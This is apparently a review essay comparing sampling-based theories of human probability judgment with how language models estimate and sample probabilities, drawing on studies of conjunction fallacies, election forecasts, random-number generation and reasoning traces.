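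To compare the two, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,451 Americans just before the 2020 presidential election and analyzed answers from the 1,162 who passed their checks. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100% to make 78 judgments about how likely Trump or Biden was to win each of three states. The questions covered single states and pairs of states, including conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities.

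People committed the conjunction fallacy on 59% of the conjunctions. Many of these were double fallacies, in which people rate the conjunction higher than both of its parts. Double fallacies are impossible in the 2011 quantum model because the second projection can only shorten the arrow. Huang and colleagues report that 62% of the fallacies were double. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) gives 37% for 553 of the same people. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so one of the papers may have swapped the labels. Even at the lower figure, about a fifth of all conjunctions produced a double fallacy.

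More surprisingly, people's estimates of Trump's and Biden's chances of winning the same state added up to more than 100% in 72% of cases, even though people made the two estimates close together. The total should be about 100%, and both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict that it will average exactly 100%, because they raise the estimate for the less likely candidate by as much as they lower the other.

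According to Imannezhad and colleagues, the quantum sequential sampler consistently outperformed the Bayesian sampler in several tests of how well the models generalize. Emmanuel Pothos is an author of both papers. Huang and Busemeyer also compared the quantum sequential sampler with the noise model on further identities and again found that it did best, although they noted some limitations.

### How sampling theorists can respond

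Both the Bayesian sampler and the noise model can produce double fallacies, in which a conjunction is judged more probable than either of its parts, although Huang and colleagues write that the noise model cannot account for them. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.10, of wind 0.12, and of both together 0.08. With β = 1, five samples for each single event and two for the conjunction, the Bayesian sampler's average estimates are 0.214 for rain, 0.229 for wind and 0.29 for both. The noise model gives the same averages if the misreading rate is 1/7 for each single event and 1/4 for the conjunction.

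This explanation works only when the events are unlikely. If the conjunction and its parts all have probabilities above 50%, a smaller sample pulls the estimate for the conjunction down further than the estimates for its parts, so any conjunction fallacies must come from chance. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people commit the fallacy in that range too.

Critics also object that drawing new samples for every question would be wasteful, when people could reuse the ones they have and avoid the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues reply that people seem to remember only a summary of their earlier samples. They admit it is puzzling that the fallacy is more common when people choose between the two statements than when they estimate each probability, since reusing samples should be easiest when both statements are in front of them. They suggest that having to give a number makes people draw more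 samples.

Another objection is that both models pull every estimate towards 50%, even for something impossible, such as a flying cat made of cheese. Sampling theorists can answer that people don't sample when they can work out the answer by reasoning. Nearly everyone, for example, says that something is certain to be water given that it is H₂O.

The comparison is also open to question because Huang and colleagues changed the Bayesian sampler before testing it. With a fixed number of samples, the original model allows only a few different answers, so they could not fit it directly to ratings from 0 to 100. In their version, people report a random draw from their adjusted beliefs instead of the average. This adds variation that the original doesn't have, and the original might have fared differently.

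Careless answers could account for some of the fallacies. Someone who moved the slider at random would commit the conjunction fallacy on about two thirds of the conjunctions, and half of those would be double fallacies. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning committed fewer fallacies. But random answers average 50%, so they can't explain why the chances people gave the two candidates usually added up to more than 100%.

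The excess was even larger for pairs of states. Two states can go to two candidates in four ways, and the probabilities of these outcomes should add up to 100%. Under both sampling models the average total is 1 + 2d, which stays below 200% even if the person is almost purely guessing. Imannezhad and colleagues report that the totals missed 100% by 125 percentage points on average. Random variation may account for part of this, but a pull towards 50% is clearly not enough to explain it.

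Chains of dependent samples, which explain why mentioning typical examples raises an estimate, may also better explain why the two estimates add up to more than 100%. If someone starts the chain at a Biden victory when asked "Will Biden win Ohio?" and at a Trump victory when asked about Trump, both estimates will be too high. Huang and colleagues did not test this version because it was not yet in a form they could fit to their data. They accept that the wording may have encouraged the effect, since people judged "Biden wins" and "Trump wins" rather than "Biden wins" and "Biden does not win". In earlier studies that stated the negation, the two estimates generally added up to 100%.

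## What in a language model corresponds to a mental sample?

Researchers use "sampling" for several things in a language model, and not all of them resemble recalling a rainy day or imagining where a ball will go. The smallest is drawing a single token. Many draws in a row produce a whole answer. A user can also ask the same question in several separate conversations (repeated sampling) or ask for several candidate answers in one reply.

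| What is drawn | What is random | Are the draws independent? | Does the model's input include earlier draws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The software's pick from the token probabilities | No, each pick changes the probabilities for the next | Yes, all the text so far |
| One whole answer | Every token pick along the way | There is only one draw | Only the answer's own earlier tokens |
| Several answers in separate conversations | Every token pick in every answer | Yes, for a fixed question and settings | No |
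| Several candidates in one reply | Every token pick in the reply | No | Yes |

A language model's answer can correspond to a single mental sample or to a finished estimate, depending on the question. If a user asks ten times for the chance of rain, each percentage corresponds to a person's finished estimate, which in the sampling theories already summarizes several mental samples. If the user asks ten times whether it will rain, each "yes" or "no" is more like one mental sample, such as a remembered day, and the user estimates the probability by counting the answers. Answers from separate conversations resemble independent mental samples, while candidate answers listed in one reply are more like a chain of thoughts, in which each depends on the ones before.

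Hu and Zhu (2026), in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, explain that lowering the temperature favors probable tokens, which is not the same as favoring probable whole answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with "rain" 60% of the time and "sun" 40% of the time. "Rain" has three equally likely continuations, so each whole answer that starts with it has a probability of 20%. "Sun" has only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the token probabilities and picks "rain" 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers would instead give "sun" a 57% chance.

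Drawing from those squared probabilities is hard, so Hu and Zhu use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method by Karan and Du. The software picks a random point in the current answer, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version depending on how probable each version is. This procedure resembles the chains of samples in theories of human judgment more closely than ordinary text generation does, but researchers run it on top of the model.

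### Models compute the probabilities that people lack

Unlike people as the sampling theories describe them, a language model computes explicit probabilities before the software samples a token. If the model's first token is its "yes" or "no" answer, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can see exactly how often it would give each answer without generating any.

This is no longer possible when the model writes a reasoning trace first. The chance that it ends up answering "yes" is then

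P(yes) = Σ P(trace) × P(yes | trace), summed over all possible traces

and there are far too many traces to add up. The token probability of "yes" after one particular trace is a poor substitute. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that the trace may already have settled on an answer. To find out how often a reasoning model says "yes", researchers have to generate many answers and count, with the same sampling error as a person counting rainy days.

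### Can a model draw from a distribution it can describe?

Counting a model's answers would reveal its probabilities if the answers were faithful draws from what it has learned. A simple test is to give the model a set of probabilities and ask it to draw from them.

In an early test of this kind, *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) asked five models for lists of 100 random outcomes, such as die rolls. When asked which distribution applied, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 named the right one more than 80% of the time. But none of GPT-4's lists of die rolls passed a statistical test for a fair die, and only 45% of Claude 2.1's did. When GPT-4 was allowed to write a program to do the sampling, the program was always correct.

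Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested how well eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, sample from 15 distributions. When the models gave 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed the test for 7% of the distributions. When they gave one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, ten of the eleven models didn't pass for any distribution.

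*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. Given a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, it chose A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature could not fix this, because on some tasks one option's token was so probable that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the software allowed at most 2.

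Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. The error averaged between 0.43 and 0.52 when GPT-4o had to draw outcomes, and 0.03 when it had to describe the distribution. This comparison favors description because the prompt stated the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. A test with opinion surveys is more convincing because the prompt did not contain the answer. When GPT-4o answered 100 questions in the role of 100 different respondents, the error against real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly.

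Part of the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the error in OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every training stage. It rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its successive stages. Gu, De and colleagues asked versions of OLMo 3 for a random digit. The version trained to reason gave "3" a probability of 69%, while the version without that training gave every digit between 6% and 14%. Such training usually rewards each response separately, but an error in simulated coin flips shows up only across many responses, because neither "heads" nor "tails" is wrong for a single flip.

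Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, confirmed that the error comes from the token probabilities, not from the software's random pick. They described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a small model, which gave "heads" a token probability of 67.8%. They then trained the model on groups of answers, rewarding outcomes that the rest of the group produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often. This lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%, still about eight times the correct value.

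Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without a random-number tool, none reliably chose between two letters with the probabilities given in the prompt. Foster also had the models play a game in which the best strategy was to choose each of two actions half the time. In one version, the three commercial models picked whichever action was listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. They chose each action about half the time overall only because Foster had listed each one first in half the prompts.

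These failures complicate the comparison with Icard's theory, in which a probability is a propensity to generate samples. By that standard, the small model's probability for heads was 68%, even though it could usually state the details of such distributions correctly. The excess of "heads" seems to come from a tendency to give that answer rather than from information about the coin. For the same reason, 95 identical answers out of 100 do not show that a model's information supports a probability of 95%.

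### Draws that depend on earlier draws

Lists do better than separate requests because the model can compensate for values it has already written, but this makes the draws dependent. Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits one at a time and included all the earlier digits in each prompt. The digits appeared almost equally often, but the model tended to avoid recent ones. When the prompt included only the latest digit, the model tended to alternate between low digits and 7. When the model wrote a list in a single reply, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten digits.

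The people in Castillo and colleagues' height experiment also avoided repeats, but their answers stayed too close to the previous one. Gemini's consecutive digits tended to be far apart. The mechanism may also differ, since people presumably remember a few recent answers, while the model's input contained every earlier digit.

### Giving the model a coin flip to judge

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) reduced the error by adapting rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, for use in prompts. The aim might be, for example, to imitate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

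1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin.
2. A prompt describes the target coin, the fair coin and the result of the flip, and asks the model whether to accept or reject the result.
3. The program keeps accepted results and discards rejected ones.
4. It repeats the process until it has enough results.

The right probability of accepting a result x is

P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of x for the target coin, Q(x) is its probability for the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should therefore accept every tails and 43% of heads. Out of 100 flips, this keeps about 50 tails and 21 heads, so 30% of the results are heads.

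Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities of heads, from 0% to 100%, and collected 100 results for each. When Llama 3.1 chose heads or tails directly, its share of heads was off by about 16 percentage points on average. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, reduced the error to 6 points. For three other models, it reduced the error from 20 or 21 points to between 5 and 11. Even a perfect random generator would be off by about 3 points with 100 results per target.

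This works even though the model still has to make a random choice when it decides whether to keep a heads, because a mistake in that choice has a smaller effect on the final results. If the model accepts heads 63% of the time when it should accept 43%, then 39% of the final results are heads, which is 9 points too many. The same 20-point mistake in a direct choice would produce 50% heads.

The models often left M out when calculating the acceptance probability, which made the result incorrect. When Xiao and colleagues told Llama to include it, the error rose slightly, to 7 points. The wording of the prompt alone also helped. When the proposed result was always heads, so that no randomness came from outside, Llama's error was about 12 points, compared with 16 for direct choices.

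A random-number tool is simpler when available, and it greatly improved the choices of Foster's models. Gu, De and colleagues found that capable models can also use a random number in the prompt. For instance, a model given 0.639 and a list of seven colors multiplied 0.639 by seven, got 4.47 and chose the fifth color. Larger models did this reliably for simple distributions, so their weakness is in producing randomness.

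*String Seed of Thought* (2025) gets randomness from the model's own text. The model writes a random string and then converts it into a choice by a fixed rule. With highly capable models, the results are nearly ideal. This seems to conflict with Gu, De and colleagues' finding that models choose biased seeds when they have to make up their own. A long string may work better because it combines the randomness of many sampled tokens.

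### Do answers drift towards the ideal?

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's spontaneous answers are biased towards what is good. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for each of 36 quantities, such as hours of television in a day. For 24 of the 36, the first number was on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.033).

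The study was based on research by Bear, Knobe and others on what people consider normal. People's idea of a normal amount of television reflects both how much people watch and how much they should watch. The same combination seems to determine which possibilities come to mind.

The evidence from the 36 quantities is weak. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065. A bigger problem is that 32 of the 36 first numbers, averaged over ten runs, were between 2 and 6 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.6 phone checks. GPT-4's ideal was below its average for 30 of the quantities, so a habit of answering with small numbers would often look like a drift towards the ideal.

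A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. Each number had a grade, and more hours earned better grades in one condition and worse grades in another. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both, but the first number it gave shifted towards the better grades. A later version of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports similar shifts for topics in public health and economics.

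This drift differs from Lieder and colleagues' utility-weighted sampling, in which very bad outcomes come to mind as readily as very good ones. If both accounts are right about people, they must apply to different tasks, such as judging a risk and thinking of a typical amount.

### Is a reasoning trace a simulated trajectory?

A reasoning trace resembles an imagined path of a ball in that the model generates it one step at a time, chance affects each step, and two traces from the same starting point can end in different answers. But a trace need not follow events in order. The model can apply a formula, correct an earlier mistake or consider several outcomes before choosing one, so a single trace may contain many imagined cases or none. The text of the trace may also misdescribe the computation that produced the answer.

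Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, tested which part of a decision reasoning improves. Players choose among four buttons that flash red or green. One button flashes red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual one. If someone presses the same button three times and sees red each time, the probability that it is the unusual one rises from 25% to

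0.9³ / (0.9³ + 3 × 0.5³) = 66%

A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the flashes. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the same flashes. The gap between this rate and the player's actual win rate measures errors in using evidence, while the gap between it and a nearly optimal player's win rate measures errors in gathering evidence.

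Longer reasoning greatly reduced errors in using evidence, and some models made fewer of these errors than people did. It only slightly improved the choice of which buttons to press. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded about 61% of the time. The top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better and were clearly ahead of the models at gathering evidence. These results suggest that a reasoning trace helps a model mainly by combining evidence already in the prompt. They do not show how well models generate possibilities internally, because "sampling" here means pressing buttons.

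If traces work like mental simulation under time pressure, they should get longer when further thought is worth the effort. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles in which two of 3 to 16 variables determined an outcome. Traces got longer as the number of variables and examples grew. With few variables, the models usually checked one pair after another. With more, they tended to go through the examples and rule out pairs that didn't fit, except on puzzles where each example ruled out few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can come to use effort rationally without an explicit reward for saving computation.

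The evidence does not establish that conclusion. Three variables give three pairs to check and 16 give 120, so even a fixed procedure would produce longer traces for bigger puzzles. The change of method is more interesting, but the number of pairs and examples explained only a modest part of it. Hamrick and colleagues' ball experiment was a stricter test because it allowed comparisons among trials with the same number of bounces. A comparable test for models would keep puzzle size constant and vary only how uncertain the answer is.

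*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning in words with simulation. Gemini 3 Pro and a much smaller Qwen model answered questions about videos of bouncing balls and flowing liquids. The models either reasoned in text or used a separate program that generated a video of what would happen. On questions about what would have happened if something had been different, simulation was better for the liquid videos, by 10 percentage points with Gemini and 17 with Qwen. On questions about the properties of the bouncing balls, reasoning in words was better by 27 points. Results on prediction questions were mixed.

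Wang and colleagues then trained a small controller to choose a method for each question, much as Smith and colleagues proposed that people switch between rules and simulation. With Gemini, the controller sent 48% of the "what if" questions and 28% of the questions about properties to the simulator. Combining the methods this way gave the best average accuracy. The simulator's advantage on "what if" questions about liquids suggests that a written trace is a poor substitute for simulating them. But the researchers had trained the simulator further, so some of its advantage may come from physics it learned in that training.

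## Do language models' probability estimates show the human pattern?

Researchers can compare a language model's probability estimates with people's without knowing what happens inside either. Human estimates lean towards 50%, so when they are combined in a sum that should equal zero under probability theory, the result is above zero if more estimates are added than subtracted. A person's repeated estimates of the same probability vary most when they average about 50%. People also often rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Language models from 2023 showed the first two patterns. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and their remaining mistakes look different.

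### Four early models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. Zhu is also one of the psychologists who developed the Bayesian sampler. The researchers wrote 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other half were predictions, for example that AI would have made full-length movies by 2025. The models estimated the probability of each event, and of combinations such as "A and B", "A and not B" and "A or B". They had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. Zhu and Griffiths asked every question at a temperature of 0, and five times at a temperature of 1.

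All four models violated the identities in the same way people do. The more the added estimates outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sum was from zero. The models' repeated answers also varied most in the middle of the scale and less toward the ends, as people's do. Both effects were weaker in the larger model of each family. In the Bayesian sampler, drawing more samples would also weaken both effects.

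Neither pattern is strong evidence that the models sample, though. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answers 50% to every question also breaks the identities in this way. A sum with one extra added estimate comes to 0.5, and a sum with two extra comes to 1. They reply that people and models rarely give one fixed answer, but a model would not need to answer 50% every time to produce similar patterns. If it gave coherent probabilities 70% of the time and answered 50% otherwise, the two sums would average 0.15 and 0.30, close to the 0.143 and 0.286 that the Bayesian sampler gives with five samples and β = 1.

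The arch is also easy to produce, because many kinds of noise will create one when answers are limited to between 0 and 1. If a set of answers averages m, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), so answers that average 2% have a standard deviation of at most 14 percentage points, while answers that average 50% can have one of up to 50 points. Sundh and colleagues used a stricter sign of the Bayesian sampler in people, an arch that reaches zero before the ends of the scale. The fitted curves for the smaller models did show more of this inward shift, but a variance estimated from five answers is typically off by about 70%, so the curves' exact shape is uncertain.

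### From predicting words to Bayesian inference

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the resemblance comes from training models to predict the next word. They treat the model's numerical answer w as the next word after the question q, and write its probability as

P(w | q) = ∫ P(w | θ) × P(θ | q) dθ

where θ is the underlying probability of the event, such as the chance of rain. A network that predicts text well would behave as if it weighed every possible θ in the light of the question and then answered accordingly, even though it contains no such step. If the answer always equals θ, the likeliest answer is the most probable value of θ. Zhu and Griffiths then approximate this value by the average:

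answer ≈ ∫ θ × P(θ | q) dθ

The Bayesian sampler's estimate has the same form, with a person's mental samples in place of the question.

The first equation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data makes no difference. This is true of coin flips but not of words. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the assumption may fail for tokens and suggest that it could hold approximately for meanings. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites later work in which language models violated exchangeability and gave evidence more or less weight depending on its position in the prompt.

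The derivation also assumes that the model reports θ accurately. GPT-4o tends to answer 42 when asked for a random number, which suggests that models favor some numbers for reasons unrelated to the question.

Replacing the most probable value with the average can produce the pull towards 50% that the derivation is meant to explain. Suppose the Bayesian sampler has β = 1 and four of five samples are rainy. The resulting distribution has an average of 5/7, or 71%, but its most probable value is 4/5, the same as the raw proportion. The estimate is therefore pulled towards 50% only if it is the average. With a β of about 0.3, as in people, the most probable value would be 92%, which is more extreme than the raw proportion.

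This problem arises only at a temperature of zero, where the model picks the likeliest answer. At a temperature of 1, it draws answers from the whole distribution, and they average to its mean. But these answers vary for a different reason than a person's do. A person draws new samples each time, while the model gets an identical question on every run. If every question carries information worth the same number of samples, the variation in the draws forms an arch that reaches zero only at 0 and 100%, without the inward shift. The derivation is best read as an analogy for how a text predictor might come to resemble the Bayesian sampler.

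### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the questions that Huang and colleagues had put to Americans before the 2020 presidential election. They did a separate run to match each of 553 participants, starting with a description such as "You are a 54-year-old female with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio". They asked the model for its first impressions and told it to answer as if nobody knew the result yet. Each run had 78 questions, for a total of 43,134 estimates.

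| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these rated above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these rated below both parts | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 100% of the two candidates' chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Correlation between the sizes of conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

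Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5 is not simply a less noisy version of a person. The two kinds of error were correlated in GPT-5 but not in people, which suggested that GPT-5's errors had a single cause. They note that the quantum model of 2011 fits this pattern, because it rules out double fallacies and links the two kinds of error. They also warn that the correlation could be an artifact of how rare the errors were.

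The correlation may have a simpler explanation. The opposite of "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 70% chance in Ohio but only a 68% chance of winning at least one of the two states. If its estimates for opposites add up to 100%, it also gives Biden a 30% chance in Ohio and a 32% chance of winning both. The same two-point error then produces a disjunction fallacy and a conjunction fallacy of the same size. GPT-5's estimates for opposite outcomes in single states added up to almost exactly 100%, so it may well have treated these opposites consistently too. The correlation also pools runs about two different sets of three states. The set of states strongly affected both kinds of error, which would make them look linked even if they were unrelated within each set.

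The model's limited memory probably also affected the results. To imitate human working memory, the researchers included only the seven most recent questions and answers in each prompt. The six questions about single states came first, so they all fitted into this window. When GPT-5 estimated Biden's chance in Ohio, its estimate for Trump might already have been in the prompt, and it could subtract that from 100. People had no such exact record. Later in the session, the estimates for single states had dropped out of the window. A conjunction estimated one point too high would then count as a fallacy, even if GPT-5 had only judged the state slightly differently the second time.

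Imannezhad and colleagues expected the length of the window to have only a minor effect but did not test this. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest it could have a large effect. They asked three models for related forecasts and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair at the stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the answers allowed one for nearly every model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The models seem to have kept their forecasts consistent largely by using their earlier answers.

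The personas' age, gender and education had no reliable effect on GPT-5's errors, apart from a weak interaction between gender and education. The 553 runs are therefore closer to one participant tested 553 times than to 553 participants. The runs are enough to estimate GPT-5's average error rates, but its correlation of 0.97 describes differences between runs, unlike the human correlation of 0.03, which describes differences between people.

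GPT-5 had presumably learned from its training data who won in 2020, but it doesn't seem to have just reported the outcome, since it put Trump about 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won. Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 of the personas on the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. Conjunction fallacies fell further, to 12.9%, so knowing the 2020 result doesn't explain why there were so few.

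### Better models or more reasoning?

GPT-5 is newer than the four early models, and it could write a reasoning trace before each answer, whereas Zhu and Griffiths had allowed those models to give only a number. Filbry and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by running the same models with reasoning on and off. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt included all the probabilities it needed, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

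Without reasoning, every model ended up assigning the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below the program's. With reasoning, the models' probabilities were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 did as well as the program throughout. In their traces, the models wrote out Bayes' rule and repeatedly checked the result, with occasional arithmetic errors.

A harder version had no exact formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on it. Models recognized that the problem called for simulation but could not run one, so they sometimes made up the output. Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a real Monte Carlo simulation and again matched the program. So models can sample when they have the tools, but the code then sets the number of samples, which need not be small.

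The protein task differs from the 2028 election, however, because a model can calculate the answer from figures in the prompt. Nobody can supply such figures for the election, or for most everyday judgments.

### Thirty answers from one model

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied everyday judgments of this sort. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 items that each pair a situation with a possible effect. For example, if there was an accident on the highway, how likely is it that traffic was worse than usual? Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times.

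People's ratings clustered near the bottom, the middle and the top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely used the middle, although GPT-5 used it more than the others did. The models' ratings agreed with people's for effects that people found very likely or very unlikely, but not for the rest. In contrast, a new group of people agreed closely with the first group, and the two groups' average ratings for 30 of the items had a correlation of 0.98.

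This is the opposite of the pull towards 50% in the Bayesian sampler. Kamath and colleagues connect it with other evidence that language models are overconfident, but their own data can't show overconfidence because nobody knows how often the traffic was worse. A rating of 90 may be more accurate than a rating of 60. Some people may also have chosen 50 to mean they had no idea.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. For every item, Gemini 3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human ratings. Raising the temperature did not fix this, because models often started producing endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Persona descriptions had little effect.

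But the two kinds of spread are not directly comparable, because each person rated an item once. The spread of human ratings has two parts:

variance of all ratings = variance of people's own averages + average variance of one person's repeated ratings

Suppose each person's average rating of an item is known, and these averages have a standard deviation of 15 points across people, while each person's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 20. A single rating from each person would then give a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²), or 25. Thirty answers from one model correspond only to the variation within one person, which is also what the sampling theories are about. Combining the answers of all eight models is more like asking several people. It brought the distribution closer to the human one, but a clear gap remained.

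For a fair comparison, Kamath and colleagues would have needed people to rate the same item several times. Sundh and colleagues' estimates for weather and politics imply that one person's answers around 50% have a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 25 percentage points. Some models' answers vary far less. In a side test on 30 items, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times it was asked about an item. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their main results because it usually skipped the reasoning trace.

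The reasoning traces look more like mental simulation than the ratings do. Kamath and colleagues read 100 traces and found that 90 considered alternative outcomes. For example, when one model was asked whether someone with a flat bicycle tire pumped it up, it wrote that the person might instead replace the tube or take the bike to a shop. Gemini 3 also wrote longer traces for items that people disagreed about more (correlation 0.50). People took somewhat longer over those items too, as they would if they kept sampling until one answer was ahead.

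However, a model that lists alternatives may not be counting them. It could settle on 85 and then mention a few exceptions to justify it. If longer reasoning meant more samples, it should also change the answer. With β = 1, going from five samples to 20 would raise the average estimate for an event with a probability of 0.9 from 79% to 86%. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 items and found no significant change in the median for any model. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the shift would be about three points with the weaker prior that people seem to have.

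### Stricter about rules than people

In Kamath and colleagues' items, many things besides the accident could affect the traffic. People seem to allow for such unmentioned causes more than models do. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect, just as rain or a sprinkler on a timer could wet a lawn.

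If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler has been off, it probably rained. If the sprinkler has been on, rain is less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This drop is called explaining away. If each cause is present half the time and always works, and nothing else wets the lawn, the probability of rain drops from 100% to 50%. The students' estimates dropped by only about 10 points, while most models' estimates dropped much more.

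To see why, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula for the chance of a wet lawn when both causes are present:

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned wets the lawn. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. Most models' answers implied strong causes and a small b, while people's implied weaker causes and a larger b. With strengths of 0.6 and b = 0.3, the correct drop is only 15 points. Much of the students' apparent error could therefore come from reasonably assuming that something else, such as a neighbor's hose, might have wet the lawn. The instructions did not specify whether to consider such possibilities.

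People also make an error that is harder to defend, which is that they tend to think rain is more likely when they hear that the sprinkler was on, even if they know nothing about the lawn. A short chain of mental samples could cause this if it started from a scene with both rain and the sprinkler, or with neither. Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested treated the two causes as independent, though some stopped doing so when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of zero, so the results don't show how a model's answers vary across repeated runs.

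*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found similar rigidity in two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model read about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimated the chance that the woman was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that she had performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

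Both models' final answers came close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own estimates, as people's had in an earlier study. But in at least 99% of sessions the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, while people's answers varied. If the woman starts with a 30% chance of being the doctor, and 60% of doctors and 2% of nurses perform surgery, her chance rises to 93%. If no nurses perform surgery, it rises to 100%. When Claude had to state these percentages at the start, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it stated them at the end, its median answer was 95%. It apparently used the percentages when they were already in the conversation.

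Vitali and Banaji then gave the models a similar task about pilots and flight attendants, and afterwards asked them to judge a Person X. Person X had been told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. People and models rated Person X's intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on scales from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning about gender and jobs.

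The charge is weaker than it looks. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models' answers in the first experiment stated, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' ratings of Person X's fairness may have been too low, but their low ratings for accuracy are consistent with their own earlier figures.

### How to tell sampling from calculation

Newer models still give incoherent probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models from late 2026, asking every question in a separate conversation. One item asked whether a textile plant would close, given reports from several sources, one of which could be careful or careless. To be coherent, the direct estimate of closure must equal the average of the estimates for these two cases, weighted by the probability of each case. Zhu and colleagues tested people on the same identity,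 using icy and frosty weather.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this total by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made larger errors, some of which remained when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models gave nearly coherent estimates on simple problems that stated every probability. Most errors came from problems with vague descriptions or several linked claims.

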